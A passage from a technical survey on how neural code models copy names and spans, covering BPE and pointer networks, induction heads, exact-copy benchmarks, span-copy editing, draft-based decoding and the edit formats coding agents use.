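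In English-to-German translation, copying scored 36.8% and the better of two BPE networks scored 33.6%. When copying produced such a word, it was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 38.6% for BPE, though BPE produced slightly more of the needed words. In English-to-Russian translation, copying scored 6.6% and BPE 18.3%, because the alphabets differ and most names need respelling. Code is closer to the German case, since a reused variable name must match its declaration exactly.

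Subword networks can also get part of a name wrong. One of the translation networks turned the fish dish *rakfisk* into the Russian for "prafisk". It had learned to translate the fragment `rak` wrongly because BPE had split some words differently in the two languages. In code, the wrong fragment can produce the name of another real variable. In *Structural Language Models of Code*, 30% of the Java completions that were wrong only in their text differed from the correct code by a single name fragment.

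Splitting names into subwords also makes sequences longer. In *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, the researchers decided against BPE partly because they expected it to make sequences several times longer. The 37% increase in Java is much smaller. They also wanted each name to match one node of the syntax tree, which is impossible when a name is split into several parts.

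Speed was also a concern, at least for the networks of 2020. A whole-word network can rank all its suggestions in one run, but a subword network needs a separate run for each partial name. Aye and Kaiser gave an example in which 56 suggestions of three units each needed 28 runs. A completion tool has to respond within about 100 milliseconds to seem instant, which allows 3.6 milliseconds per run. Their own network averaged 109 milliseconds per run, so they judged subword output too slow for completion. Karampatsis and colleagues, who used a much smaller vocabulary, reported that finding ten suggestions took a fraction of a second and considered this fast enough.

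### Direct comparisons of copying and spelling

Few researchers have compared subword units with copying on code. Chen and colleagues tried BPE in preliminary experiments for SequenceR and found it less effective than copying, but published no figures. BPE may have done worse because SequenceR's small training set gave the network little practice at spelling names. Karampatsis and colleagues didn't compare their subword model with Li and colleagues' pointer network because no full implementation was available. In the earlier version of the work, Karampatsis and Sutton suggested adding a pointer to their subword model, so they saw the two methods as compatible.

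In *Code Completion using Neural Attention and Byte Pair Encoding*, a small project at Delft University of Technology, Arkesteijn, Saldanha and Kostense (2020) directly tested whether BPE could replace pointer networks. They rebuilt Li and colleagues' completion network for Python with a BPE vocabulary of 8,000 units in place of whole values. The network predicted 69.9% of units correctly without a pointer and 58.0% with one, and they concluded that BPE was a suitable replacement.

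The result is weak evidence for that conclusion. They trained on less than 5% of the data for eight passes and suspected that their own pointer code was faulty. The 12-point drop in accuracy also suggests a fault, because a pointer that adds nothing should do little harm when the gate can learn to ignore it. They also did not train a network with whole words and a pointer on the same data, which is the comparison needed to answer the question.

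They compared their results with Li and colleagues' published scores, but used the JavaScript scores by mistake. The Python scores wouldn't have been comparable either, because predicting the next fragment of a name is a different task from predicting a whole value.

*Pointer-Generator Networks for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2024) reports that adding a pointer to a subword network slightly improved translation between some pairs of related languages. The network with the pointer did slightly worse than the plain one both on sentence pairs that shared the most units, where the pointer should have helped most, and on those that shared the fewest. The gate also favoured copying in odd places, such as when translating the Spanish *quiero* into the Catalan *vull*, which share only the letter *u*. BPE can also hide similarities between words. The vocabulary held *propuesto* and *proposat*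 as whole units, so the pointer had no shared `prop` to copy.

### Tokenisers in current models

BPE became the standard despite little evidence from direct comparisons. The survey *Deep Learning for Code Intelligence* (2024) lists CuBERT and CodeBERT, two early Transformers trained on code, among the models that use it. According to *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (2023), most learned repair systems had also adopted it. One exception was VRepair, a system for fixing C code, which kept whole words and used a copy mechanism. Open general-purpose models that also write code, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, use byte-level BPE with more than 100,000 units.

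The choice of tokeniser, the program that splits text into units, is hard to reverse. *CodeBPE* (2023) explains that the tokeniser becomes part of the model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that every later use of the model depends on it.

BPE suits names made of common words and is least efficient on strings with no common parts, such as access keys and hashes. Most hashes are written in hexadecimal, which has 65,536 possible four-digit strings. These strings are all about equally frequent in random data, so merges rarely build long units from them.

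Even a real name can split into many short units if its words are rare in the training text. Karampatsis and colleagues found that BPE divided the German `vormerkmedienauflister` into ten units, or 2.2 characters per unit. At that rate, the 40-character hash that identifies a version of a project in the version-control system Git would take about 18 units. If a model reproduced each unit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole hash right 83% of the time. At 99.9% per unit, it would succeed 98% of the time, while a pointer over whole tokens would need only one correct choice.

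Karampatsis and colleagues' Java results can't show how well their network handled strings of 15 characters or more, because their software replaced each one with an empty string.

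## How Transformers copy without a copy mechanism, and how accurately

Most current code models have a subword vocabulary and no pointer, yet they repeat function names, file paths and whole blocks of code from their prompts. They do this with attention heads, the parallel attention computations in each Transformer layer. Some heads learn to copy during training without being designed to, probably because so much text repeats itself. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in a large collection of web text had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

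### Induction heads

The best-understood way that Transformers copy is the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Take a Java fragment whose last line is unfinished:

```java
String nonMasterNode = startServer();
ensureStable(non
```

Suppose the tokeniser splits the name into `non`, `Master` and `Node`, so the next token should be `Master`. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that predicting it this way takes two attention layers. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for `Master` records that `non` came before it. In the later layer, a head at the last position, the second `non`, attends mostly to positions whose vectors record a preceding `non`. It therefore attends to `Master` on the first line and raises that token's score. A single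 layer can't do this, because the vector for `Master` initially contains nothing about `non` for the second `non` to match.

Once the model has written `Master`, the same two steps lead to `Node`, and the model has copied a name that may not have been in its training data. But the heads continue past the end of the name, and after `Node` they also raise the score of the `=` on the first line. The correct token is a closing bracket, so other parts of the network have to outweigh the induction head.

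Unlike a pointer, an induction head only adds to the score of a vocabulary entry, whose probability still depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the network gives `Master` a score of 1, `Null` a score of 3, and all other tokens negligible scores. `Master` then has a probability of 12%, which rises to 95% if the induction head adds 5 to its score. If a weaker match added only 1, the model would still write `Null`.

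To copy a token, an attention head must attend to the right place and pass on the token it finds there. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training examples that strengthened them. A measure that included both where a head attended and what it wrote identified these examples better than a measure of attention alone.

### How copying develops during training

According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and that disabling them removes most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

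The heads in the two layers develop together. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a small Transformer learned a task that required finding a match and copying what followed it. Around step 200 of training, heads in the first layer started attending to the previous token, heads in the next layer became induction heads, and the loss dropped. The timing makes sense because neither kind of head can solve the task alone.

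In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation predicts when induction heads form from only the context size and the batch size (the number of text passages in each training update). Model size made no difference. The heads formed more readily when pairs of neighbouring tokens recurred often and reliably in the training text.

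Accurate copying can take much longer to develop. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and tested it at intervals. Each test prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to supply the remaining six. The training loss levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

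When models learned to copy depended more on the number of training updates than on the amount of text. Models with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 all learned basic copying after about 38,000 updates, although the largest batch size used four times as much text as the smallest. With dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the surge in copying came after 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

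Part of the suddenness may come from the test, which counted an answer as correct only if it reproduced the whole ending. If accuracy on each token rose steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting six tokens in a row right would go from 2% to 26% to 74%. The comparison with grokking is also loose, because the training loss measured the prediction of ordinary text. Copying random strings contributes little to that loss, so a flat loss doesn't show that the model had stopped improving at copying.

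It is also unclear how many heads take part in copying. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues removed heads one at a time, starting with those that seemed to copy least. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute something. Heads may also compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that in a model with 160 million parameters, some heads became better at induction as others weakened, while in a model with 14 million parameters, nearly all heads changed in the same direction.

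### Copying through the output layer

Even when attention finds the right token, the model must still produce it through its output layer, which has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Godey and Artzi argue that this layer makes copying harder to learn than it should be.

A model typically summarises each position in a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, but its vocabulary may have 100,000 entries. In training, every entry's score produces an error signal, and the output layer compresses these signals to the length of that summary before the rest of the network can learn from them. In a model with 135 million parameters, Godey and Artzi found that this compression lost more than 99% of the signal, measured by its size. A pointer has one row per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary entry, so it compresses the signal much less, and it kept up to 85% near the start of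 a text.

One experiment tested copying at different vocabulary sizes with a task in which a single random symbol repeats, so the model only has to write the same symbol again. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary Transformer was right 34% of the time. The same network with a pointer solved the task at every vocabulary size tested.

Their design uses a soft switch much like the pointer-generator's, but the gate depends on the probability of a special copy entry in the vocabulary. An extra position works like Merity and colleagues' sentinel, so the model falls back on the vocabulary when nothing in the context fits. The pointer added about 0.5% more parameters to a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

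In another test, each prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. The models with a pointer and full attention predicted the second copy almost perfectly. On 2,048-token prompts, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, although it had trained on texts of that length. On short prompts, the models with a pointer had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, evidently because the pointer did part of the copying.

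The gains on code were smaller. After fine-tuning, the pointer raised the pass rate of the full-attention model from 20.4% to 21.1% on one set of Python programming tasks and from 16.9% to 17.5% on another. Models that could attend only to the previous 256 tokens gained 3.8 and 4.7 points, probably because the pointer gave them access to the rest of the text.

Most of the benefit came from training with the pointer. When Godey and Artzi stopped the pointer's error signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the improvement disappeared. A cache, which had clearly helped Karampatsis and colleagues' recurrent network, gave no improvement when added to an ordinary Transformer after training. The pointer also didn't help models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 entries is too small to cause the compression. Larger models have longer summaries relative to their vocabularies,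 so they may benefit less, but the experiments stopped at 1.7 billion parameters.

### How small errors add up

The risk of misspelling a name grows with its length, and the same is true of a copied passage. If each token is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy of n tokens is pⁿ:

| Accuracy per token | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
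| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

A model that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time makes at least one error in about two in five copies of a 500-token function. Copying such a function perfectly 99% of the time requires about 99.998% accuracy per token.

In practice, some tokens are riskier to copy than others. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how far the correct token's score was ahead of its closest rival's while a model copied text. The lead was large for most tokens, and the errors clustered at the few where it was small. Suppose a model copying a 500-token span always gets 498 tokens right and gets each of the other two right 80% of the time. The chance of a perfect copy is then 64%, about the same as with 99.9% accuracy on every token, but correcting just those two tokens would make the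 copy reliable.

Copying accuracy also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, it still misses a correct token with a probability of 99.9% about once in 1,000 draws. If it always takes the most probable token, a copy goes wrong only when another token scores higher than the right one. Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable token in their main tests, so the failures they report come from wrong rankings, not random draws.

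### Why repeated text is harder to copy

Induction heads find their place in the source by matching recent tokens, which is ambiguous when the source repeats itself. This is a shortened version of a test for FastAPI, a Python web framework:

```python
"detail": [
    {"type": "missing",     "loc": ["query", "needy"]},
    {"type": "int_parsing", "loc": ["query", "skip"]},
    {"type": "int_parsing", "loc": ["query", "limit"]},
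]
```

When a model copying this block reaches the last `"query", "`, all the text since the start of that line also appears in the line above. A head that matches only those tokens will favour `skip` and `limit` equally. To choose correctly, the model has to use earlier text, such as the `skip` it has just written.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this with copying by position, in which a model writing the 40th token retrieves the 40th token of the source. That method is always correct, but the distance back to the source token changes with the length of the source, so the network has to compute it. They proved that no single-layer Transformer with the usual position encodings can copy every binary string of up to five digits. Two layers are enough in principle, but the small networks they trained used a mixture of the two methods,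 and when a copy failed, attention periodically went to nearby wrong tokens.

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on deliberately repetitive text. In one test the models copied strings made up of two different symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long. In another they rewrote 200 to 500 measurements from a repeating signal as a Python list. All five failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. In a further test, with the length fixed at 1,000 symbols, three of the models did worse the more exactly the string repeated itself. The researchers set Gemini to a low level of reasoning and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so the models might do better with more of it.

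*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copy random letters almost flawlessly but sometimes write far too many or too few when the source is a long run of one letter. Every position in the run looks the same, so the model can't find its place by matching. It can easily copy the next letter, but it needs to keep count to know when to stop.

Some Transformers provably can't copy a long run of identical letters and then stop. The proof covers networks whose only information about position is an adjustment to the attention scores that stops changing beyond a certain distance. Because computers round numbers, adding one more letter to a long enough run leaves the network's output exactly the same. If such a network copies a long run correctly, it then keeps writing the same letter until it runs out of space. The proof doesn't apply to rotary position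 encoding, which most current models use, but small networks that use it also failed in the experiments.

Both groups made position easier to use. Guo and colleagues' network records how far each token is from the start of the string as a set of remainders. With divisors of 5, 7, 11 and 13, position 23 becomes 3, 2, 1 and 10, and no other position below 5,005 has the same four remainders. The trained network was nearly perfect up to about that length. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break, so that a token and its copy are in the same column. A model with 1.4 billion parameters then copied 92% of strings about four times as long as those it had trained on, while the same model with rotary encoding copied none. Each string was on a single line. A copied function has many lines, and the number of rows between it and the source varies between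 prompts, so the method may work less well on code.

Names and ordinary statements rarely repeat in this way. Lookup tables, arrays of zeros and test data often do.

### A benchmark of exact copying

Zhang and colleagues built four tests in which a model has to reproduce a span of its input exactly:

- In the code test, the model briefly explains a block from an open-source Python project and then quotes it. There are 229 test cases.
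- In the contract test, it extracts clauses from company filings and returns them in JSON, a structured data format (141 cases).
- In the literature test, it quotes a passage from a medical paper (145 cases).
- In the key test, it reproduces a synthetic private key, a long string of random characters (250 cases).

The plain versions of three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, produced an exact match on code in 54%, 80% and 96% of cases, respectively. On random keys, they did so in 54%, 67% and 43% of cases. The average over all three models and four tests was 51.9%.

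The errors took two main forms. Models sometimes changed characters in the middle of a span, as when one wrote `Ipv` instead of `IPv` in a key but copied the surrounding characters correctly. They also continued copying the source past the end of the requested text, though in the literature test one model stopped after the first sentence of a passage. Changes within a span can also look like improvements. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) note in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that models asked to copy text tend to correct its typos, change its capitalization or even fix its factual errors.

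### Controlling the copy from outside the network

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CopyGen, leaves the model unchanged and adds three small networks that help determine when to copy, how far to copy and when to stop.

The software finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If that stretch has at least five tokens, one of the small networks decides whether to start copying or let the model continue as usual. Another predicts how many tokens to copy, and the software proposes that many tokens from the source. If the stretch appears in several places in the source, the software can try several continuations and keep the one from which it accepts the most tokens.

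To decide when to stop, CopyGen runs the model over the proposed text and calculates a margin for each token, which is the token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The third network adds a correction of up to 8 points in either direction. The software accepts tokens until it reaches one whose corrected margin is zero or less. Suppose the proposal has six tokens and the requested span ends after the fourth. The numbers are invented:

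| Proposed token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's margin | 9 | 8 | −0.4 | 7 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Correction | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Corrected margin | 9 | 8 | 1.6 | 7 | −1.2 | 5 |

Without corrections, the model would drift at the third token or, if it got past that, overrun at the fifth. With them, CopyGen accepts the first four tokens and discards the rest. The margins at the third and fifth tokens are close, so a fixed rule can't treat them differently. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on the contract, literature and code tests from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the learned corrections raised it to 72.9%.

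CopyGen raised average exact-match accuracy across the three models and four tests from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also generated output about 15 times faster, because the software can accept many tokens in one step. Methods that use the input as a draft solely to speed up generation left accuracy at 51.9%, as intended. An older kind of span pointer, trained on top of the same models, scored 32.1%.

Other forms of copy-constrained decoding forbid text that isn't in the source. Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch does this for tasks such as marking the names of people in a document. When the model starts to quote, the software allows only tokens from the input. After that, it allows only the text that comes next in the source or a closing quotation mark. The model may split a word into different tokens than the input does. For example, the input might contain `Hello` as one token while the model writes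 `Hel` and then `lo`, so the software has to allow any token that fits the remaining characters. LogitMatch guarantees that each quotation appears somewhere in the input, but the model can still quote the wrong passage or stop too early.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar constraint. Models using it averaged 51.6%, slightly below the plain models, and got no contracts right, because contract clauses have to go inside JSON text. The constraint did not change the average on random keys, which suggests that many of those failures involved stopping or losing the place rather than inventing characters.

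On code, simpler methods did better than CopyGen. A rule that copies the longest matching continuation of the source scored 92.9%, compared with 82.7% for CopyGen. Qwen3-4B accounted for the entire difference, scoring 86.5% with the rule and 55.0% with CopyGen. But the rule got no contracts or keys right, so it isn't a general solution.

### Copying the text or understanding the request

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce exact copying and that explicit control is needed while the model writes. Their fine-tuning results only partly support this. Fine-tuning used the same training examples as CopyGen's small networks but adjusted the model itself. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

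| Model and test | Plain model | CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, contracts | 5.7 | 13.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, literature | 68.3 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 54.1 | 55.0 | 97.4 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, keys | 53.6 | 74.8 | 56.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, contracts | 16.3 | 34.8 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, literature | 77.2 | 86.2 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
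| Qwen3-8B, code | 80.3 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, keys | 67.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| Ministral-8B, contracts | 19.1 | 22.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Ministral-8B, literature | 41.4 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Ministral-8B, code | 96.1 | 96.5 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Ministral-8B, keys | 42.8 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |

Fine-tuning alone averaged 91.3%, compared with 70.3% for CopyGen without fine-tuning. On contracts, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B from 8 correct answers out of 141 to 127. The model probably learned which text to include and how to format it, since 658 examples would hardly be enough to teach it to copy long clauses accurately.

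The published examples show how particular those conventions are. In the contract example, a stray document code from the page layout, `201380721_5`, interrupts a clause, and the expected answer includes it, so a model that sensibly left it out would get no credit. In the literature example, the source contains the citation mark "[33]" but the expected answer doesn't, so an exact copy would count as wrong. If the test cases resemble these examples, some of the scores measure how well a model guesses the expected answer.

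The wording of the request also had a large effect. Plain Qwen3-8B scored 80.3% on code with the original instructions, and 71.2% and 89.5% with two paraphrases, although its ability to copy was the same each time. CopyGen's corrections carried over poorly to contracts. After training only on literature and code, CopyGen left Qwen3-8B's contract score at 16.3%, but it kept most of its gains in similar tests on literature and code.

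The random keys are the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim, because the instruction only asks for the text and the characters have no meaning to interpret. Fine-tuning on 2,250 examples raised Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, only from 53.6% to 56.0%, while CopyGen alone reached 74.8% and the two together reached 90.4%. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to have had real trouble copying long random strings. Fine-tuning worked much better for the two larger models.

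### Stronger models

Zhang and colleagues also tested three commercial models with the same prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of them, scored 97.4% on code and 99.2% on keys without any help. It did much worse on literature (77.2%) and contracts (56.0%), the two tests where the expected answer is hardest to guess. GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, both small and inexpensive, scored 65.5% and 90.8% on code, and both scored about 80% on keys.

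Wen and colleagues found that the same DeepSeek model often failed to copy repetitive strings. Random characters are evidently easier for a strong model to copy than a long string that repeats the same few symbols, because almost any short stretch of a random key occurs only once.

Neither study included the strongest closed models of late 2026. Those models may copy more accurately, but a high score on random keys wouldn't be enough to show that, because DeepSeek also scored high.

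## Copying whole spans and editing by reference

A programmer who asks a model to fix one line of a 300-line file usually wants the other 299 lines back unchanged. A model that rewrites the whole file generates those lines one token at a time, using as much computation per token as it does for the fix. Liu (2026) measured this repetition in *Copy-as-Decode*. In 154 edits to short documents such as meeting notes and technical specifications, 97.8% of the tokens in the correct result were in lines already in the original. The share was 74.1% in 164 bug fixes to short Python functions and 78.8% in 164 JavaScript fixes.

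The documents averaged about 660 tokens, and a typical edit needed only about 15 new ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, took about 24 milliseconds per token on Liu's hardware. At that speed, rewriting a document takes about 16 seconds, of which the new text accounts for about a third of a second. The model can also make a copying error at each token it repeats.

### One action for a whole span

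The copy mechanisms of 2016 to 2019 didn't help with this, because they copied one token per step. Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2020), in *Copy That! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans*, gave a recurrent encoder-decoder an action that copies any span of the input in one step. At each step the decoder either writes one token from its vocabulary or performs Copy(i:j), which copies the input tokens from position i up to, but not including, position j. Positions start at 0, so for the input `a b c d e`, Copy(0:2) writes `a b`.

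The score of a span depends on its two ends:

s(i:j) = (W [r_i ; r_{j−1}]) · h

Here r_i and r_{j−1} are the encoder's vectors for the first and last tokens of the span, concatenated. W is a learned matrix and h is the decoder's state. One softmax covers both the vocabulary scores and the span scores, much as in CopyNet. The number of spans grows with the square of the input's length, from 1,275 for a 50-token method to 11,325 for a 150-token method, so the design uses a lot of memory on long inputs.

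Span copying complicates training because the decoder can produce the same output in many ways. Suppose the input is `a b c d e` and the correct output is `a b f d e`. The decoder can generate `a` and `b` from the vocabulary or copy them, choosing separately for each token, which gives four ways to produce `a b`. Copying both as one span is a fifth. The decoder can also produce `d e` in five ways, and `f` can only come from the vocabulary, so there are 25 ways to produce the whole output.

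Panthaplackel and colleagues train the network to raise the total probability of all 25. Ling and colleagues had used the same idea for copying single words. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the output, and each row of this table uses results from the rows above it. The action probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Correct next actions | Probability of finishing correctly |
|---|---|---|
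| `a b f d e` | stop (0.9) | 0.9 |
| `a b f d` | write `e` (0.2), copy `e` (0.5) | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| `a b f` | write `d` (0.1), copy `d` (0.2), copy `d e` (0.5) | 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.639 |
| `a b` | write `f` (0.6) | 0.6 × 0.639 = 0.383 |
| `a` | write `b` (0.2), copy `b` (0.5) | 0.7 × 0.383 = 0.268 |
| nothing | write `a` (0.1), copy `a` (0.2), copy `a b` (0.5) | 0.3 × 0.268 + 0.5 × 0.383 = 0.272 |

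The route that copies both two-token spans has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135, half of the total. The 16 routes that go token by token together contribute only 0.024, because every extra decision loses some probability to wrong actions. Training therefore pushes the network towards long spans without an explicit rule favouring them.

The same issue comes up when the trained network generates output. Beam search would treat "write `a`, write `b`" and "copy `a b`" as separate candidates, so Panthaplackel and colleagues add up the probabilities of candidates that have produced the same text. When copying a span makes one candidate longer than the others, the search also waits to extend it until the others reach the same length.

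They tested the network on Java bug fixes that Tufano and colleagues had collected. The network read a whole faulty method, with no mark on the bug, and had to write the whole corrected method. Accuracy is the share of exact matches on the first guess:

| Model | Methods of up to 50 tokens | Methods of 50 to 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues' original network | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| Copies single tokens | 14.8% | 7.0% |
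| Copies spans | 17.7% | 8.0% |
| Copies spans, trained to always take the longest | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| Copies spans, trained without the sum over routes | 16.9% | 2.5% |

Span copying added 2.9 points on the short methods and one point on the longer ones. The last two rows test the training method. Always copying the longest span did slightly worse than copying single tokens on the short methods. It also left the network with few good alternatives, so the correct fix was among its top 20 guesses only 33.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the full method. The version without the sum learned to accept any correct next action, whatever remained to be written, and mostly copied one token at a time. This did little harm on short methods, but longer ones required dozens of correct decisions in a row.

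The full network copied long spans. On the short methods it made about three multi-token copies per fix, with an average length of 9.6 tokens. On the longer methods the average length was 29.5 tokens.

Panthaplackel and colleagues also found that the network that copied single tokens ranked the unchanged buggy method higher among its guesses than the network that copied spans. On the short methods, the buggy method's mean reciprocal rank was 0.74 for the first network and 0.28 for the second. A score of 0.74 means that the unchanged method was usually the network's first or second guess. Panthaplackel and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which nearly every correct step is a copy, so the network learns a strong tendency to copy and has trouble producing a different token at the one place that matters. When a whole span takes a single step, the change makes up a much larger share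 of the decisions.

*Seq2Edits* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2020) reduced the choice further. Its Transformer edits the input from left to right, and each edit has a label, an end position and a replacement. Each edit starts where the previous one ended, so a pointer chooses one position in the input instead of one span from thousands. To correct "After many years he still dream", the first edit keeps everything up to position 3 and the second inserts a comma there. The running time depends on the number of edits, and the model corrected grammar up to 5.2 times as fast as one that rewrote the whole sentence. Stahlberg and Kumar tested it on English and Russian text, not on code.

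Zhang and colleagues, who built CopyGen, trained a span pointer on top of newer Transformers, which they kept frozen. Its average over their four copying tests was poor, but on the code test it raised exact matches from 76.9% to 85.0% and generation speed from 58 to 336 tokens per second. That test is close to the best case for a span pointer, since the network only has to quote code and doesn't have to find or fix anything.

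### The input as a draft

A model without a span pointer can still avoid most of the delay in generating text, because a Transformer checks text much faster than it writes it. Writing is slow because the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before. If software guesses the next 15 tokens, one run of the model over all 15 gives its own prediction at every position, and the software keeps the guesses up to the first disagreement. Speculative decoding usually gets its guesses from a smaller model. In an edit, the original file can supply good guesses without running a second model.

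Take a function with a bug in its second line:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width + height
```

A model is rewriting a function to fix a bug and has produced `def area(`. The software finds the same text in the original and proposes what follows it, `width, height): return width + height`. If each word and symbol counts as one token and the line break is ignored, the model's predictions match the first seven proposed tokens, up to the second `width`. The model then predicts `*` where the proposed text has `+`. The software keeps the seven tokens, adds the model's `*` and discards the rest, so one run of the model has produced eight tokens. The text is the same as the model would have written alone, because the software never keeps a token that the model wouldn't have chosen.

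*Inference with Reference* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) calls this method LLMA. The software searches a reference text for the most recently generated tokens and proposes up to k of the tokens that follow the match. Matching on a single token worked best, with k between 14 and 18, and longer drafts added little speed. LLMA was 2.2 to 3.1 times as fast as ordinary decoding at answering search queries and reusing cached answers. The LLaMA models in these tests reproduced answers written by a stronger OpenAI model, so the speedups apply to LLaMA's own answers only if those overlap with their sources to the same degree.

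When the last three tokens match an earlier sequence in the conversation, *CopySpec* (Dumitru, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the ten tokens that followed it. It keeps an index of every three-token sequence in the conversation, so a lookup takes no longer as the text grows. The researchers built a test in which the user's second request asks for a variation on the first answer. On the coding questions, Qwen2.5-72B's speed rose from 5.1 to 5.6 tokens per second for the first answer and from 4.6 to 9.3 for the second, which could copy from the first. Even on HumanEval, where a model writes short Python functions from descriptions, 37% of the tokens came from copied drafts and the speed rose from 5.0 to 7.0.

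Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with CopyGen on their exact-copying tests, averaging over three models:

| Method | Tokens per second, all four tests | Tokens per second, code test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| CopySpec | 192.1 | 111.8 |
| LLMA | 282.5 | 109.7 |
| CopyGen | 901.0 | 91.4 |

On code, LLMA and CopySpec were a little under twice as fast as ordinary decoding. CopyGen was slower than both on code, although it had by far the highest average speed, mostly because it wrote the random keys at 2,677 tokens per second. Each answer in the code test opens with an explanation, where the software has nothing to copy.

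A match can be accidental, because code is full of short sequences such as `for i in range(` that recur with different continuations. Each false match wastes part of a model run, and Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *To Copy or Not to Copy* that these accidental repeats slow down copy-based drafting. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal state to detect whether it is about to copy. The classifiers' AUC was above 0.99, meaning they scored a real copy above a false one more than 99% of the time. The researchers' software drafts from the context when the classifiers predict copying and uses a small drafting network otherwise.

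### How coding agents state an edit

Drafting makes a rewritten file cheaper to produce, but the model still has to output the file. Coding agents, which read and change files through software tools, often ask the model for a description of the change instead, and ordinary software applies it. The same fix to `area` looks like this in four common styles:

```
Unified diff
  @@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
   def area(width, height):
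  -    return width + height
  +    return width * height

Search and replace
  old:     return width + height
  new:     return width * height

Line numbers
  replace line 2 with:     return width * height

Tagged lines
  replace line 2:f1 with:     return width * height
```

The fifth style is to write out the whole file. A unified diff, the format that the version-control tool Git displays, starts with line numbers and repeats some unchanged lines around the edit. The tag `f1` is a short code that the agent's software computed from the old line and showed to the model next to that line.

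Coding agents use different edit formats. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher _can1357 (2026) described the tools in use that February. OpenAI's Codex used its own diff format. Anthropic's Claude Code used search and replace, as did Google's Gemini, which tolerated some differences in whitespace. The code editor Cursor had trained a separate 70-billion-parameter model to merge a rough draft of an edit into the file. Cursor also reported that rewriting the whole file worked better than diffs for files under 400 lines.

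How many tokens a format saves depends on the length of the file. Liu wrote the correct answers to 97 of the edits in several formats and counted the tokens. For 31 documents, whole-file rewriting took 21,533 tokens, a unified diff 2,080 and search and replace 1,389. For 33 short Python functions, whole-file rewriting took 1,774 tokens and the diff 1,813. A diff of a one-line fix to a ten-line function leaves out little code, and its headers and context lines cancel the savings.

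### Quoting the old text or pointing at it

Search and replace requires the model to reproduce the old text exactly, and the unchanged lines in a diff must also match the file. Line numbers let the model refer to the old text without copying it, and each is only a token or two, but models are bad at referring to lines by number.

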